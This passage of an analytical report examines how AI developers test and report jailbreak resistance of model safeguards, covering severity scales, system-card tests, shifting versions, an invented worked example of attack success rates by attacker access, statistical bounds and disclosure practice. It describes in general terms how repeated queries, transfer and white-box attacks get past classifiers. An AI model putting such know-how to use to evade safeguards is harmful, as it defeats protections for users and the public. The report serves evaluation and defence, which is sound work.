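A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a level that assessors may raise but not lower.

A jailbreak's severity on this scale depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today it would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Adding the scores also hides differences between jailbreaks, since a narrow one that greatly helps experts can get the same total as a broad one that helps them less.

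The table compares the four frameworks, using GovAI's own summary of its recommendations.

| Item | GovAI | Goel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Anthropic's severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Covered only through separate results for each deployment | Public attacks | No measure | Only how easily attackers can get the technique |
| Feedback | No separate item | No separate item, but testers log the attack's settings | No measure | No axis |
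| Budget or effort | How easily people can bypass the safeguards | No separate item, but testers log the attack's settings | No measure | Effort and skill needed to use the technique |
| Knowledge of the policy | No separate item | No separate item | No measure | No axis |
| Operating point | False positive rate | Not part of the gap | False positive rate | No axis |
| Success criterion | Shared benchmarks | One evaluator for both tests | The defence allows the exchange and a judge finds harm | Gain over existing tools |
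| Version tested | Reassessment after new findings | Recorded in the test log | No measure | Depends on the tools available at the time |

The four frameworks are strongest on what counts as success and weakest on what the attacker knows and sees. A developer could follow all of them without telling readers whether the attackers saw scores or had read the policy.

### Two companies' system cards

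OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests that together provide much of the missing information. OpenAI ran both without its production classifiers, so the results measure the AI model's own resistance.

| Item | Static test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models | Adaptive attackers based on internal red-team exercises |
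| Feedback | None, since the prompts are fixed | The model's answers during the conversation |
| Budget | A fixed set of prompts | Results for a range of attempts |
| Success for the attacker | The model fails to refuse unsafe help | At least one attempt gets unsafe help |
| Check on overfitting | Half the prompts come from an attacker not used in training | None of the attackers were used in training |

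OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the static test. Its description of the two tests doesn't mention whether the attackers had read the policy.

The static test favours the new model because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat older ones. OpenAI warns in the card that it therefore expects lower scores for those older models. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts the same way, some of the difference comes from that choice. Using an attacker that played no part in Astra's training doesn't remove this bias, since its prompts could still suit the older model's weaknesses.

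The multi-turn test counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the budget, so its result can differ greatly from an average over attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resists an average of 99.79% of prompt injection attempts hidden in outside material. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 50% chance in about 330.

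The card also reports that refusals of harmless requests increased as resistance improved. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 0.2% of severe requests unsafely, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but unnecessary refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, so an attacker whose account has already drawn attention may face stricter safeguards than a new user.

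In the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5. Users can learn the direction of the change from this comparison, but an outside tester would need the rates to reproduce the operating point.

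Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means CJS-4, there could still be a jailbreak at CJS-3, which the scale calls high severity. The result also means little unless the reader knows what access and how much time the testers had. Finding no such jailbreak after a week of testing by people who know the classifiers is much stronger evidence than finding none in a week of user complaints.

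The earlier card for Fable 5 covers internal and external red-teaming of its cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports that Fable 5 does about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker Opus 4.8, because the classifiers detect such tasks and Anthropic has Opus answer them. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on biological evaluations, would treat these as different kinds of evidence, since it separates tests of a model, of a configured system, of a set of safeguards and of the effect on human performance. Fable 5's low score on cybersecurity tasks describes the configured system and doesn't by itself show what would happen if someone tried to evade the classifiers.

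### Results for a particular version and attack

Developers can change a safeguard within days, even while outsiders are testing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with all production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

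The name "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore refer to a system that refused almost none of the requests or one that refused all of them. Results for one release also don't reliably hold for the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after noticing that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

A change meant to help harmless users can make an old robustness figure obsolete. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The percentage doesn't show how many of the newly allowed requests came from attackers, so Anthropic would have to repeat its attack tests to find out whether the change weakened the safeguard.

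A company that has just repaired a safeguard may have a very good figure for the attack that prompted the repair. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier stops the technique that led to US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". This is useful evidence that the repair worked. As a measure of general robustness, however, it is a static test of one attack, and the next attacker has good reason to try a different one.

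Relative figures are even harder to interpret. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The share blocked could have risen from 9% to 90%, or from 0.5% to 5%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, so some of the extra blocks may be false positives.

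Even a plain claim to have jailbroken a model can be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed success shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute by counting successes unless both sides agreed beforehand on what qualifies as a jailbreak.

### A worked report

A fuller report could include the details in this invented example. Version 2.1 of a classifier screens prompts for a chat service. In every test, the testers try to get answers to the same 300 prohibited requests. They count a request as a success if at least one attempt within the budget gets past the classifier and receives an answer that a named judge considers useful to the attacker. They measure false positives on harmless prompts from the service's own users.

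| Test | What the attacker has | Budget per request | False positive rate | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | A fixed list of known jailbreaks | 1 attempt | 1% | 0% (0 of 300) | 0% to 1.0% |
| Transfer | A different guard model to practise on | 10 attempts | 1% | 8% (24 of 300) | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Query | The service's decisions, but no scores | 200 attempts | 1% | 22% (66 of 300) | 17.7% to 27.0% |
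| Query, lower threshold | The service's decisions, but no scores | 200 attempts | 3% | 12% (36 of 300) | 8.8% to 16.2% |
| White-box | The weights, threshold and written policy | 200 attempts on the service, and a week with a private copy | 1% | 58% (174 of 300) | 52.3% to 63.4% |

The white-box team also tries every input that worked in the transfer and query tests at the same threshold. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, except that the first row gives a one-sided upper limit.

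A company that published only the first row could truthfully advertise that no known jailbreak works, even though a patient user whose only feedback was refusals would still get answers to more than a fifth of the requests. A critic could publish only the last row and truthfully say that the classifier fails more than half the time, but if the company keeps the weights private, most of its attackers won't have the access the white-box team had.

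The company could also make the query result look better by counting attempts instead of requests. If the attackers made 53,400 attempts and 66 worked, it could report that 99.9% of attempts failed, even though the attackers succeeded on 22% of their requests.

Lowering the threshold cuts the attack success rate from 22% to 12%, but it also adds 20,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless requests a day.

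The query attackers had 20 times as many attempts as the transfer attackers, so the 14-point difference between them in the complete table isn't purely an effect of access. The white-box team had the policy as well as the weights, and the table can't separate their effects. The testers would need to run another query test in which the attackers have the policy to do that.

The confidence intervals account only for random variation in which requests the testers drew from a larger pool, not for differences in skill between teams, which may matter much more.

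### What zero successes can establish

The 1.0% in the first row comes from the rule that FAR.AI applied to its failed searches. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

The result is still consistent with a true rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who drew another 300 attempts from the same source would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. An operator worried about even a single dangerous answer needs a much larger test, or a limit on how many attempts one person can make.

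The formula also needs independent attempts. Testers often produce a long list by rewording a short one, and if a classifier recognises one version of a prompt it may well recognise the others. When each of several prompts appears in *m* versions whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the list is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. For 30 prompts in ten versions each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 300 attempts to about 55 and raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5%. If all ten versions always have the same outcome, only 30 attempts count and the bound is nearly 10%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, so they should report how many distinct prompts they started with.

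Missed successes also raise the upper bound. FAR.AI's automated grader missed about 24% of real successes. If the grader in the invented test had the same miss rate, 300 recorded failures would give an upper bound of about 1.3%.

The most important condition is that the bound applies only to attacks from the same source. The static test drew on known jailbreaks, so its 1% limit does not cover attacks that someone designs after studying the classifier. Extending the limit to those attacks would be a large error, since the query test in the table had a 22% success rate with the same classifier and requests.

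The same reasoning applies to hours of searching. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak against their final system. If red-teamers found universal jailbreaks independently and at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 3 per 1,700 hours, or one every 570 hours. A constant rate is doubtful, because people learn as they search and tell one another what works. The criterion was also demanding, since a universal jailbreak had to get highly detailed answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also compare systems by how often red-teamers found weaknesses and how quickly they found the first, which is still informative when nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

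### What to publish and what to show an auditor

A developer could object that a report like the one above helps attackers. They would learn from it that persistence works and roughly how much they need, and a breakdown by subject would show them where to start. OpenAI says it published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the full report has details that attackers might use. The company also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private but has shown them to selected outsiders for comment.

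The objection is convincing for some details, such as a working prompt, which gives an attacker a method. It isn't convincing for a success rate of 22%, which gives an attacker only a reason to look for a method. Someone who can query the service can learn by trying whether repeated attempts eventually work. The false positive rate also reveals little, since it doesn't give the score at which the classifier flags an input.

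Whether to publish the written policy is harder to decide. Uber's researchers found that the list of allowed requests helped attackers more than anything else they tested, which is a reason to keep the full text private. But users need to know what a service will block, and outsiders can't tell a missed attack from a permitted request without knowing the rules. Anthropic has published fairly detailed lists of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, so a test of those classifiers should assume that attackers have read the lists.

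A developer could divide the details like this:

| Item | For the public | For an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Access and feedback | Whether attackers had weights, scores or only decisions | How the testers got that access |
| Budget | Attempts, hours and money | Full logs of the attacks |
| Knowledge of the policy | Which version the attackers had, if any | The full text and guidance on borderline cases |
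| Operating point | False positive rate and the kind of harmless prompts | The threshold and raw scores |
| Success | Criterion, rate and the judge's error rate | Prompts and answers |
| Version | Name, date and which safeguards were on | Weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed |

Auditors also need a way to check that the developer hasn't replaced an embarrassing result. For each test, Goel and colleagues recommend keeping a log of the prompts, responses, model version and attack settings, with a registry of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. A developer could publish the hashes on the day of the test and keep the files private. An auditor who later received the files could recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones to confirm that the files hadn't been altered. This wouldn't reveal an unfavourable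 result from a test that the developer never registered, so the auditor would also need to know which tests the developer had planned.

Companies have reasons for secrecy besides safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that developers often say little about how they test for biological risks. Epoch's researchers accept that developers may withhold some details to avoid spreading dangerous information, but doubt that this is the only reason. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point to reputation and legal liability. A company that has advertised its resistance to red teams has an incentive to play down a successful jailbreak, and a written record of the problem might later help someone who sues it.

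Both writers have reported jailbreaks or tested models for developers, and they say the developer usually controls the result. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The developers also grade the severity of each report themselves, often by rules that outsiders can't see. But anyone can join Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks without such an agreement, and researchers can publish their findings after coordinating the date with the company.

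Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Software companies have had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of security flaws.

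A waiting period fits Anthropic's severity scale. On that scale, a public technique scores higher for discoverability than one a trusted researcher has kept confidential, so publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it can make it more severe. This is not a reason to withhold the success rate indefinitely, or to withhold the budget and the attacker's access even temporarily.

An auditor can make up for details withheld from the public only if the auditor is free to contradict the developer's headline figure. SecureBio's report shows that an auditor can do this without giving attackers a method. The report, published on 2 December 2026, 15 days after the model's release, described the early version's failure, the configuration in which it occurred and OpenAI's repair.
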